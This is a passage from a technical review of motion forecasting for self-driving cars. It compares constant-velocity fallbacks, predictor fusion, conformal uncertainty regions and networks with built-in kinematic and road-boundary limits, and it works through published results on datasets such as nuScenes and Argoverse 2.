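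1. It moves the vehicle forward by one time step at its current velocity.
2. It looks up the predicted velocity at the new position and time.
3. If the map shows that a vehicle is unlikely to be there, the velocity at that spot is meaningless, so the software reuses the previous one.
4. It repeats these steps until the end of the forecast.

The patch in step 3 is a constant-velocity fallback for a single step, and it needs only the last velocity. It works well for short gaps. For a car driving at 10 m/s through a bend with a radius of 20 m, reusing the velocity once puts the path about 7 cm outside the true one. After four steps the error is about 1.1 m, more than half the width of a car. The software then looks up velocities beside the predicted vehicle, so it may keep finding empty road and continue straight on.

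Kamenev and colleagues use a second correction to reduce a related problem, the buildup of small errors in bends. For each spot, their maps also contain an arrow pointing back to where the vehicle was one step earlier. If this arrow doesn't line up with the velocity, the software shifts the path slightly.

PredictionNet's patch responds to empty spots on the map and doesn't test acceleration or curvature, so a feasibility check would need a modified version. Kamenev and colleagues don't measure the patch's effect separately. On Nvidia's recordings, the whole system had an ADE of 0.62 m over 3 seconds, compared with 1.10 m for a handcrafted forecast that followed the lane at constant speed. The endpoint errors were 1.36 m and 2.65 m, respectively. At least on this dataset, the lane-following rule predicted ordinary traffic much less accurately than the network did.

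The team also combined the two forecasts in a real car, which drove about 530 km. The car used the network for the first 3 seconds and the handcrafted predictor from 3 to 5 seconds, mainly to save computing time.

### The network's next candidate

Most networks output several candidates, so a system could use the most probable one that passes the check. This takes almost no extra computation, and a better candidate often exists. But the system can identify that candidate only in hindsight, and the second most probable candidate may be no better than the first.

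There may also be no feasible candidate. If each of HPTR's six forecasts had an independent 89.1% chance of failing, all six would fail in 0.891⁶ ≈ 50% of scenes. Failures probably occur together, which would raise that share.

Lower-ranked candidates may be less feasible too, because training usually constrains them less. In *RuleFuser*, Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on Boston traffic and tested it on Singapore traffic. Its most probable forecast left the road in 0.90% of cases. The rate was 1.44% for its top five forecasts and 3.89% for its top twenty. If these rates are averages over the candidates, which the paper doesn't specify, the less probable forecasts left the road more often.

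A more serious problem is that the next candidate may describe a different manoeuvre. Suppose the network gives the silver car a 70% probability of pulling out, 20% of waiting and 10% of creeping forward, but the forecast of pulling out turns slightly too sharply and fails the check. Once the system removes that forecast, the probability of waiting rises to 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 67%, and the ego vehicle may keep its speed. Repairing the turn would have preserved the prediction that the car will probably pull out. Using the next candidate also tends to favour forecasts in which the car stays still, because a stationary car can't break a limit on acceleration or curvature.

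The candidates can also share an error, since they come from the same inputs and network. If the map lacks the lane that the silver car is about to use, all six forecasts may be wrong. Even separately trained networks can share an error, as in Sun and colleagues' ensemble.

### A second predictor in parallel

A different kind of predictor is less likely to make the same mistake. Li and colleagues switch completely from one predictor to the other, whereas Veer and colleagues run a learned predictor, Trajectron++, alongside a rule-based one and mix the two forecasts. The rule-based predictor plans a trajectory for the other vehicle as if it were controlling that vehicle.

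It first assumes that the driver wants to follow the nearest lane, judged by distance and direction. It then generates a tree of smooth trajectories that branch out from the vehicle's current state, and rates each branch by four rules, in order of importance:

1. Avoid collisions, assuming that all other vehicles keep their velocity.
2. Stay on the centre line of the lane.
3. Point along the centre line.
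4. Obey the speed limit.

A driver may break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one, for instance by leaving the centre line to avoid a collision. The reward for a branch reflects this order:

R = Σ (a^(n − i + 1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/n).

Here n is the number of rules, and ρᵢ measures how well the branch satisfies rule i (it is negative if the branch breaks the rule). The step function is 1 for a satisfied rule and 0 for a broken one, and a is a constant greater than 2. With a = 3, the four rules are worth 81, 27, 9 and 3 points. A branch that satisfies only the collision rule scores 81, while one that breaks only that rule scores 39. The small term ρᵢ/n ranks branches that satisfy the same rules.

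The predictor then gives each branch a probability proportional to exp(R/ζ), where R is the branch's reward and ζ is a constant called the temperature. Ignoring the small term, a branch that satisfies every rule scores 120, and one that breaks only the speed limit scores 117. The lawful branch is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely at ζ = 1, but only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely at ζ = 3. A higher temperature therefore gives more probability to branches in which drivers break rules.

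Each predictor draws 20 sample trajectories covering 4 seconds. The system chooses how many to take from each according to its belief, a pair of weights that add up to 1. If the learned predictor's weight is 0.3, about 6 of the 20 final samples come from it and 14 from the rule-based predictor.

The system updates the belief every half second by comparing where the vehicle has gone with where each predictor had expected it to go. Let s be a predictor's score, which is higher for a smaller error, and let b be its current belief. The subscripts L and R stand for the learned and the rule-based predictor. The system calculates

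α = (s_L · b_L) / (s_R · b_R)

and then the new belief in the learned predictor:

(1 − γ) · α^η / (1 + α^η) + γ · b₀.

The learning rate η controls how strongly new evidence counts. The last term mixes in a little of the starting belief b₀, in case the driver changes behaviour and the other predictor becomes the better one.

Suppose both beliefs start at 0.5, the learned predictor is off by 2 m, and the rules are off by 0.5 m. The score exp(−error) gives α = e⁻² / e^−0.5 ≈ 0.223. If η = 0.5, then α^η ≈ 0.472 and the fraction is 0.472 / 1.472 ≈ 0.321. With γ = 0.02, the new belief in the learned predictor is 0.98 · 0.321 + 0.02 · 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

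Veer and colleagues used η = 0.1 in their experiments, which makes the belief much less responsive. In the same example, it falls only to 0.46. It would also stay at 0.46 if the errors remained at 2 m and 0.5 m. This is because the formula applies the exponent to the old belief as well as to the new evidence, so earlier observations quickly lose their influence.

### What the fusion gained

The table shows results in metres on three datasets. ADE here is the average over all 20 samples, and minADE is the ADE of the best sample. The last measure is the mean endpoint error in the worst tenth of cases.

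| Dataset | Measure | Learned | Rules | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (small version) | ADE | 2.38 | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| | minADE | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| | Endpoint error, worst tenth | 11.10 | 11.74 | 10.03 |
| nuScenes | ADE | 2.40 | 1.82 | 2.09 |
| | minADE | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| | Endpoint error, worst tenth | 10.08 | 11.76 | 10.32 |
| Lyft | ADE | 2.78 | 2.36 | 2.55 |
| | minADE | 1.05 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
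| | Endpoint error, worst tenth | 13.20 | 18.23 | 14.76 |

Fusion has the lowest minADE on every dataset, but the rules alone have the lowest ADE. In the worst cases, fusion is best only on nuPlan, and the learned predictor does better on nuScenes and Lyft. Veer and colleagues emphasise fusion's consistency. Averaged over eight measures, fusion was 4 to 5% worse than the best predictor on each measure, compared with 8 to 40% for Trajectron++ and 65 to 79% for the rules.

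The belief update seems to have contributed little to this. If the system had always taken half its samples from each predictor, its ADE would have been the average of the two predictors' ADEs, or 2.02 m on nuPlan, 2.11 m on nuScenes and 2.57 m on Lyft. Fusion's ADE was only 2 to 8 cm lower, as expected if the belief rarely moves far from one half. The lower minADE probably comes mostly from mixing two kinds of forecast in the 20 samples. That helps a planner that can hedge, but it doesn't identify which forecast to trust.

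The belief has further weaknesses as a guide to replacing a rejected forecast. It reflects only how well each predictor did half a second ahead, and forecasts of a car turning at a junction and going straight may be nearly identical for that first half second. The belief also takes time to form, so it is still at its starting value for a car that has just come into view. In these datasets, the system made only about 15 to 17 predictions per vehicle on average, over roughly 8 seconds.

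Speed could be a problem too. A prediction for one vehicle took 0.087 s, including 0.070 s for the rule-based predictor. Ten vehicles in sequence would take almost 0.9 s, though Veer and colleagues point out that the two predictors could run at the same time.

Tong and colleagues later replaced the belief update with an algorithm called SQUINT. For one version of the system, SQUINT guarantees that under stable conditions the average loss approaches that of the best single predictor over time, even though nobody knows in advance which one that is. They also tested a version that gradually discounts old evidence, for a car that drives from one city to another. The guarantee doesn't cover rare scenes, where the predictor that does best on average may be the wrong one to use.

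### Weighing the network by how familiar the scene is

RuleFuser, a system by Patrikar and colleagues, combines rules with a neural network without first measuring how well each one predicts. It uses evidential learning, which estimates how much training data supports each forecast. The rules and the network score the same set of candidate trajectories. The rules assign each candidate a number of imaginary past examples, and the network adds an estimate of how many similar examples were in its training data. A candidate's probability is its share of the total.

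With invented numbers, suppose the silver car can either wait or pull out:

| Source of the examples | Wait | Pull out | Probability of pulling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Network, familiar junction | 60 | 240 | 80% |
| Rules and network, familiar junction | 140 | 260 | 65% |
| Network, unfamiliar junction | 6 | 24 | 80% |
| Rules and network, unfamiliar junction | 86 | 44 | 34% |

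The network rates pulling out as more likely by the same margin at both junctions, but it has only a tenth as much evidence at the unfamiliar one, so the rules mostly determine the forecast there.

Patrikar and colleagues tested this on forecasts after training the network in Boston. The table gives the error of the most probable forecast over 3 seconds and how often that forecast left the road or hit another road user's recorded path.

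| Predictor | Boston: ADE | Off road | Collision | Singapore: ADE | Off road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.47 m | 0.15% | 0.75% | 0.88 m | 0.90% | 0.67% |
| Rules | 1.30 m | 0.03% | 1.16% | 1.21 m | 0.01% | 0.37% |
| RuleFuser | 0.54 m | 0.15% | 0.66% | 0.92 m | 0.51% | 0.55% |

In Singapore, the unfamiliar city, RuleFuser cut road departures by 43% and collisions by 18%, but its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the network's in both cities. Patrikar and colleagues say the rules' errors are large because the rules provide no way to infer what a driver intends.

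The same trade-off looks better for plans. In a separate test of RuleFuser as a planner in Singapore, the share of plans that left the road fell from 0.45% to 0.01%, and the share with collisions fell from 0.59% to 0.34%. ADE rose from 0.76 to 0.96 m, but displacement error matters less for a plan. The tests were open-loop, so the plans' safety over a whole drive remains unknown.

These results also conflict with those of Veer and colleagues, whose similar rules had a lower ADE than the learned predictor. Patrikar and colleagues used a newer network, more rules and a shorter horizon. The quality of the network is a likely explanation. If so, a rule-based replacement becomes harder to justify as networks improve.

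An evidential system can also become less certain instead of using rules. Patrikar and colleagues mention a 2023 forecasting method by Itkina and Kochenderfer that falls back to an uninformed prediction in unfamiliar situations. They note that this doesn't work for planning, because the ego vehicle must eventually choose one plan. But "it could do either" is a legitimate forecast for the silver car, and it may be the most accurate one available.

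### Widening the forecast into a region

A planner can make use of such uncertainty if it knows how far the forecast might be off. Conformal prediction calculates this from past errors:

1. Run the predictor on K recorded cases and measure each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For 90% coverage, take the error at position 0.9 · (K + 1), rounded up, and draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.

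With 1,000 recordings, the radius is the 901st smallest error. The true position then lies inside the circle with at least 90% probability, as long as the new case comes from the same mix of situations as the recordings. The method works for any predictor, including a handcrafted one.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, applied it to constant-velocity forecasts on nuScenes. At 6 seconds, 90% coverage required a radius of 24 m. If the silver car were waiting 40 m ahead of the ego vehicle, its circle would cover the street from about 16 to 64 m ahead. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle would be 60 m along the street by then, so it would have to slow down even if the silver car never moved. The circle still covers less road (48 m) than the reachable sets that formal methods use, which would cover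 about 76 m for a car moving at 10 m/s under the earlier assumptions. But the circle, unlike a reachable set, may miss the car in up to one case in ten even if all assumptions hold.

The circle can miss the actual position far more often when the mix of situations changes. When Long and colleagues calibrated the radius on straight driving and tested it on turns, coverage dropped to 67%. Changing the city barely affected coverage. Modified versions of the method restored 90% coverage on turns by enlarging the radius to 30–37 m, but an engineer has to specify in advance how different the new situations might be.

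A fallback replaces only rejected forecasts, which are not a random sample of traffic. If they come mainly from bends and unusual manoeuvres, a radius calibrated on all traffic will probably be too small for them.

Newer methods try to make the region smaller or better shaped. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) calculates separate margins along and across the lane for different types of situation. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) predicts the uncertainty in a vehicle's acceleration and turning rate and passes it through a kinematic model. It then scales each position error by the predicted spread in that direction, which turns the circle into an ellipse. An ellipse that extends 12 m from its center along the lane and 2 m across it has a sixth of the area of a circle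 with a 12 m radius.

The 2026 highway method sets the margin separately for each time step, as Long and colleagues did for the circles they drew along one forecast. A car can therefore be inside the region 90% of the time at every step and still leave it at some point on more than 10% of drives. If errors at the 12 half-second steps of a 6-second forecast were independent, the car would stay inside for the whole forecast only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time. Errors at neighbouring steps are closely related, so the actual figure would be higher. *When Environments Shift* (2026) aims for regions that contain other road users over the whole planning horizon, even when conditions differ from those in the calibration data.

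The most direct way to calibrate a fallback's region would be to use only cases in which the check rejected the network's forecast. Coverage of 90% requires at least nine such cases. With nine, the radius is the largest of their errors, but a stable radius would take many more cases. The mean of those errors, measured over the whole forecast, is f.

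## Does building the limits into the network remove the need for a fallback?

The main alternative to checking forecasts and replacing those that break a motion limit is to use a network that can't produce them, which removes this reason for a fallback. The network predicts how a driver accelerates and steers, and a kinematic model, the equations that turn these controls into a path, calculates the positions. SafetyNet's planner already works roughly like this, and forecasting networks can do the same for other road users.

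### One step through a kinematic layer

The common choice is the unicycle model that SafetyNet's decoder uses to update position, heading and speed in each time step, but with acceleration as a control instead of jerk. The model itself doesn't limit the controls, so many networks pass each raw output z through the function tanh, which always lies between −1 and 1, and multiply the result by the limit. With a limit of 8 m/s², the acceleration is 8·tanh(z):

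| Raw output z | tanh z | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.245 | 1.96 m/s² |
| 1 | 0.762 | 6.09 m/s² |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 8.00 m/s² |
| −50 | −1 | −8.00 m/s² |

Suppose the silver car is driving along the x axis at 10 m/s and the network outputs −0.5 for acceleration and 0.1 for curvature. The layer, which limits curvature to 0.3 per metre, turns these into −3.70 m/s² and 0.030 per metre. After 0.1 s, the car has moved 1 m, its heading has turned by 1.7°, and its speed is 9.63 m/s. In the next step it moves 0.96 m, which takes it 2.9 cm to the side.

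Clipping values at the limit would also work, but small changes to a value beyond the limit would then have no effect on the output, so training would get no signal about how to correct it. With tanh, training still gets a signal because the curve always slopes a little.

Training still compares predicted positions with recorded ones and propagates the error back through the equations to the controls, so it doesn't need recordings of the drivers' pedal and steering inputs.

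### The first versions

*Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* describes an early layer of this kind, developed at Uber, which uses a more detailed model with two axles and caps excessive controls. On Uber's own recordings, 26.0% of the network's forecasts turned too sharply without the layer, and none did with it. Adding the layer barely changed the position error after 6 seconds (from 4.25 m to 4.21 m) but reduced the heading error from 7.7° to 4.9°. A model built on constant turning rate and acceleration also kept every forecast feasible, but its position error was 4.61 m, apparently because it was too rigid for complex manoeuvres.

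The two-axle model needs a car's centre of mass, wheelbase and front wheel angle, but the system can observe the car only from outside. Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectron++*, point out that these quantities are very hard to estimate while driving, so they use the unicycle model for vehicles, which needs none of them. Their network outputs a probability distribution over the controls, which the unicycle model converts into a range of possible positions.

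Girase and colleagues' network predicts only the acceleration. The steering comes from pure pursuit, a method that picks a point on a given path at a distance L ahead of the car and steers along an arc to it. If the point lies a distance d to the side, the curvature of the arc is 2d / L². With L = 10 m and d = 1.5 m, it is 0.03 per metre. The given paths are lane centre lines, plus one that continues in the car's direction of travel in case the map doesn't include the driver's intended path. The network was about as accurate as GoalNet, the version without the pure pursuit layer, and needed only half the training data to match it.

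A kinematic layer guarantees only the limits that engineers build into it. Girase's layer limits acceleration and curvature, and no forecast broke either limit. But 7.9% to 9.5% of forecasts still broke the 10 m/s² limit on lateral acceleration, compared with 17% to 26% for GoalNet. A permitted curvature can still be too sharp for the car's speed, as in the Karlsruhe group's checks. A check that included the lateral limit would still have to reject those forecasts.

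### Limits for pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrians can stop suddenly, step sideways and turn on the spot, so a vehicle model doesn't suit them. Baden and colleagues use the unicycle model for vehicles and cyclists. For pedestrians, they compared three models by how closely each could reproduce the recorded movements in Argoverse 2.

| Model | What the network controls | ADE when reproducing recordings |
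|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | Velocity in two directions | 0 |
| Double integrator | Acceleration in two directions | 0.0002 m |
| Unicycle | Acceleration and turning | 0.521 m |

The single integrator fits perfectly because it allows almost any motion. A pedestrian could go from standing still to the speed limit of 10 m/s in one time step, an acceleration of 100 m/s². The double integrator rules this out by limiting acceleration to 8 m/s² and still reproduces the recordings almost exactly, so Baden and colleagues chose it.

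They then added the layers to HPTR. They also gave the network separate components for each type of road user and used a handcrafted score of which neighbours matter most to guide its attention. The table shows minADE6 in metres after equally long training. The last column is the average of the others, weighted by each type's share of the dataset.

| Version | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Published average | Weighted average |
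|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTR | 0.96 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| With kinematic layers | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| With all changes | 1.03 | 0.47 | 1.42 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The published averages match the unweighted mean of the three road-user types, so cyclists count for a third of the result although they make up 2% of the road users. When each type is weighted by its share of road users, the complete network is 7 cm less accurate than HPTR, about half the published difference.

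Training for twice as long improved the complete network's published average to 0.90 m. The official version of HPTR reached 0.69 m, but it trained for two and a half times as long as this longer run and used a different loss. Baden and colleagues lacked the computing time to match that training, so how much accuracy a fully trained network loses to the limits is unknown.

### The error floor

The limits reduce accuracy on Argoverse 2 but barely reduce it in the two Uber experiments. The condition of the recordings is a likely reason for the difference. The table gives the error of the most probable forecast.

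| Recordings | Measure | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, smoothed by a tracker with the same kinematic model | Error after 6 s | 4.25 m | 4.21 m |
| nuScenes, all within the limits | ADE | 2.05 m | 2.04 m |
| Argoverse 2 vehicles, 29% outside the limits | ADE | 2.24 m | 2.50 m |

A network with the limits built in can't reproduce a recorded trajectory that exceeds them. To measure the effect, Abouelazm and colleagues fitted a kinematic model to each recorded vehicle trajectory as closely as the limits allow. The fitted trajectories were still off by 0.21 m on average and by 0.59 m at the end, so the lowest average error a network with these limits could reach on these recordings is about 0.21 m. Baden and colleagues found nearly the same minimum, 0.206 m, for all road users together.

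Part of this error comes from the recording. Song and colleagues show an example from the first version of Argoverse where the tracking software switches from one car to its neighbour. If such a switch moves the recorded position 3.5 m sideways halfway through the forecast period, a forecast that exactly matches the original car's path will have an ADE of about 1.75 m.

Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the kinematic layer's loss of accuracy to the floor. The layer raised minADE6 from 0.88 to 1.10 m. Although this 0.22 m increase appears to match the floor exactly, noise of this kind adds to the error of both networks, because HPTR can't predict a random jump either.

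The true floor may also be lower than 0.21 m. Baden and colleagues describe their procedure as greedy, meaning it picks the best control for the next step without looking further ahead. One misplaced point can pull it away from the recorded trajectory, and a procedure that optimised the whole trajectory at once might stay closer to it. If the 73% of recordings within the limits cause no error, the other 27% have an average error of 0.206 / 0.27 ≈ 0.76 m, which is a lot for jitter of a few centimetres.

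The layer may also make accurate forecasts harder to learn, because a mistake in one control affects every later position. If the predicted heading is 1° off at the start, the predicted position of a car driving straight at 10 m/s is about 1 m too far to the side after 6 seconds. A network that outputs positions directly can still predict the later positions correctly after getting the first second wrong.

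### Keeping forecasts on the road

A kinematic layer contains no information about the road. Three methods add it in different ways.

PRIME, the method by Song and colleagues, reverses the order of SafetyNet's steps by generating handcrafted candidates first:

1. A search of the map finds the paths the car could follow, about three per car on average.
2. For each path, a generator combines 35 final speeds with 9 sideways offsets. It uses the same kind of polynomials as SafetyNet's fallback.
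3. A filter removes candidates that exceed the limits on speed, acceleration or curvature. On average, 484 remain.
4. A neural network scores them, and the system outputs six that aren't too similar.

Every forecast is feasible because the network only chooses among trajectories that are already feasible. On the first version of Argoverse, PRIME had a higher average error than LaneGCN (a minADE6 of 1.22 m, compared with 0.87 m) but a lower miss rate. All six of its forecasts ended more than 2 m from the true position in 11.5% of scenes, compared with 16.3% for LaneGCN. When Song and colleagues randomly deleted up to 60% of the observed positions, PRIME's miss rate rose by 3.6% of its original value, while the other networks' rates rose by 30 to 40%.

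PRIME fails when the true path lies outside its set of candidates. This often happened when noisy tracking gave the wrong initial speed or heading, because every candidate then started with that error. The noise that causes false alarms in a feasibility check can therefore also cause PRIME to fail. PRIME can also apply stricter road limits than it did on Argoverse. The dataset has no data on static obstacles, so the filter couldn't test for them, and the generator assumed that every lane was 5 m wide.

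*Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) leaves the network's design unchanged and changes the coordinates it works in. For each lane the car might follow, the software converts the whole scene to the lane-based coordinates that SafetyNet's candidate generator uses, so that a bend becomes a straight line. The network makes its forecasts in these coordinates and the software converts them back, so a forecast of "straight on" follows the bend. This makes leaving the road less likely but not impossible, since the network can still forecast a large sideways offset. The method also sets no limits on acceleration or curvature.

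Abouelazm and colleagues build in both kinds of limit:

1. The software finds the lanes the car may be in, based on its position and heading.
2. It searches the map for all lanes reachable from there and groups them by driving direction, such as straight on or right.
3. For each direction, it traces the outermost left and right edges as two lines with a point every metre. It keeps up to six such pairs.
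4. For each pair of opposite points, the network outputs two weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the points is one point of the path.
5. The network also outputs an acceleration for each time step, which a scaled tanh keeps within ±8 m/s².
6. Pure pursuit drives a simulated car along the path at these accelerations.
7. The network scores the results, and the system outputs six.

Suppose two lanes run in the same direction and are 7 m wide in total. A weight of 0.25 on the left edge puts the path 1.75 m from the right edge, in the middle of the right lane. If the weight rises to 0.75 over the next 40 m, the car changes lanes. No pair of weights can put the path outside the edges, but the limit applies to the car's centre, so a weight of 1 would put half of the car over the left edge.

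### What the limits cost and gain on Argoverse 2

The table shows the results of Abouelazm and colleagues, who tested only vehicles. The network in the last column uses boundaries as well as a kinematic layer.

| Measure | HPTR | With kinematic layer | With boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE6 | 0.88 m | 1.10 m | 0.95 m |
| minFDE6 | 1.71 m | 2.01 m | 1.82 m |
| ADE of the most probable forecast | 2.24 m | 2.50 m | 2.27 m |
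| FDE of the most probable forecast | 5.60 m | 6.12 m | 5.51 m |
| All six forecasts end over 2 m away | 26% | 31% | 30% |

None of the boundary network's forecasts broke the limits on acceleration or curvature, compared with almost nine in ten of HPTR's. The ADE of its most probable forecast was 3 cm higher than HPTR's. Replacing HPTR's rejected forecasts with constant-velocity ones would raise HPTR's ADE to an estimated 4.2 m, so for these limits, building them into the network is far better than using that fallback. Abouelazm and colleagues didn't test the easier option of leaving HPTR unchanged and repairing its output afterwards.

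The boundaries helped most on the left U-turns, which HPTR forecast badly. The endpoint error of the most probable forecast fell from 30.3 m to 28.0 m with the kinematic layer alone, and to 8.5 m with boundaries. The kinematic layer restricts how a car can turn but does not indicate that the driver might turn round, whereas the boundaries include this among the possible directions. Even so, all six forecasts missed the true endpoint by more than 2 m in every U-turn.

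### Tests on altered roads

The researchers also tested both road-based methods on scenes in which they had bent the road ahead of the car. They kept the road behind the car and the car's past path the same, but slowed the car where necessary so that it could take the bend. For LaneGCN, the table gives the total probability of forecasts that leave the road, and for HPTR, the share of forecasts with at least one point off the road.

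| Road ahead | LaneGCN | LaneGCN, road straightened | HPTR | HPTR with boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| One bend | 38.2% | 3.1% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Two bends | 63.9% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Ripples | 61.2% | 2.9% | 61.0% | 0.3% |

Abouelazm and colleagues tested 100 scenes, each altered many times, and summarise their results as a fall in the failure rate from 66% to 1%. A scene probably counts as a failure if any of the changes makes the forecast leave the road, since 66% is higher than the rate for any single type of change and so can't be an average.

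Hallgarten and colleagues noticed that the original networks' forecasts hardly changed when the road did, and suspected that the networks mostly extend the car's past movement. But removing the past movement from LaneGCN's input made it slightly worse on two bends (68.6% off the road), so losing that information didn't make the network use the map properly.

Their tests also included a handcrafted rule that follows the lane at various constant accelerations, much like a fallback. On the recorded roads, the rule's minADE was 2.41 m, against 0.65 m for LaneGCN. On roads with two bends, the rule did slightly better than LaneGCN, with 2.18 m against 2.37 m, although the rule could make more forecasts per scene. LaneGCN with the straightened road had an error of 0.99 m. Under this kind of distribution shift, a lane-following fallback would therefore improve little on the failed network, while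 a network with the road built in would more than halve the error. On the recorded roads, straightening increased LaneGCN's error by 9 cm.

These tests favour methods that follow the road, because nobody drove on the altered roads. The researchers created the "true" path by bending the recorded one in the same way as the road, so the tests don't include drivers who would have cut the corner or stopped.

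### Diffusion planners

Recent planners for the ego vehicle often use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in several steps until a trajectory remains. Different noise leads to different trajectories, but *FIRE-Drive* (2026) points out that some of them may not be acceptable in the scene. *FIRE-Drive* restricts the starting points of this process to places that the car can reach and where it is allowed to drive. Later stages of the network then shape the trajectory in detail, so the restriction does not apply to the final plan.

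Diffusion planners usually predict the noise to remove, which has no meaningful curvature. *FeaXDrive* instead predicts the finished trajectory at every denoising step, so training can penalise sharp curvature and the running system can push the trajectory towards the drivable area. Like SafetyNet's penalties on jerk and curvature, these measures make violations rarer but don't rule them out, so plans from either system would still need a check before the car drives them.

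### What is left for a fallback

Building limits into the network makes checking for them redundant, but a trajectory can still be rejected for other reasons. SafetyNet's planner needed its fallback despite its kinematic decoder, and four of the five main reasons for using it involved road edges, obstacles or other road users. Road edges can also be built in, as Abouelazm and colleagues demonstrate for forecasts, but a limit on how close the vehicle gets to other road users would still depend on forecasting where they will go.

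Methods that build road boundaries into the network also need a correct map. In Abouelazm and colleagues' test, the search for boundaries failed in 0.28% of Argoverse 2's 250,000 scenes, or about 700, because the map had gaps in the drivable area or missing lanes. The paper doesn't specify what the network outputs without boundaries, but a car on the road still needs a forecast in those places. These failures probably cluster, since a missing lane affects every vehicle that uses it.

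Even when the map is correct, a driver may leave the area it permits. Suppose the broken-down lorry is in the oncoming lane, and a driver behind it pulls out into the ego vehicle's lane to get past. The boundary network allows only legal driving directions, so all six of its forecasts would keep that driver on the other side of the road, either behind the lorry or passing through it. PRIME's candidates end at most 2.5 m from the centre of a lane the car could legally follow, so PRIME would probably fail too. HPTR could at least predict the manoeuvre. Neither the boundary network paper nor the PRIME paper reports how often recorded drivers leave the permitted area, so there is no figure for road limits equivalent to the 0.21 m floor.

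Built-in limits also can't prevent forecasts that are feasible but wrong. For these, Baden and colleagues suggest a different warning signal, a large gap between the neighbours the network attends to and those their handcrafted score ranks as important. In their final network, the correlation between this gap and the forecast error was only 0.12, so the gap accounts for between 1 and 2% of the variation in error, which is too little for deciding which forecasts to replace.

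For the driver behind the lorry, a useful fallback would have fewer limits than the network it replaces. The system could keep the limits on acceleration and curvature but drop the road limits once the car crosses the centre line, just as Pek's reachable sets drop a traffic rule when a driver breaks it. Girase's extra path is a simple version of this that ignores the map from the start. It continues in the car's direction of travel, so it can follow a driver who is already crossing the line, but it can't show when that driver will pull back in.
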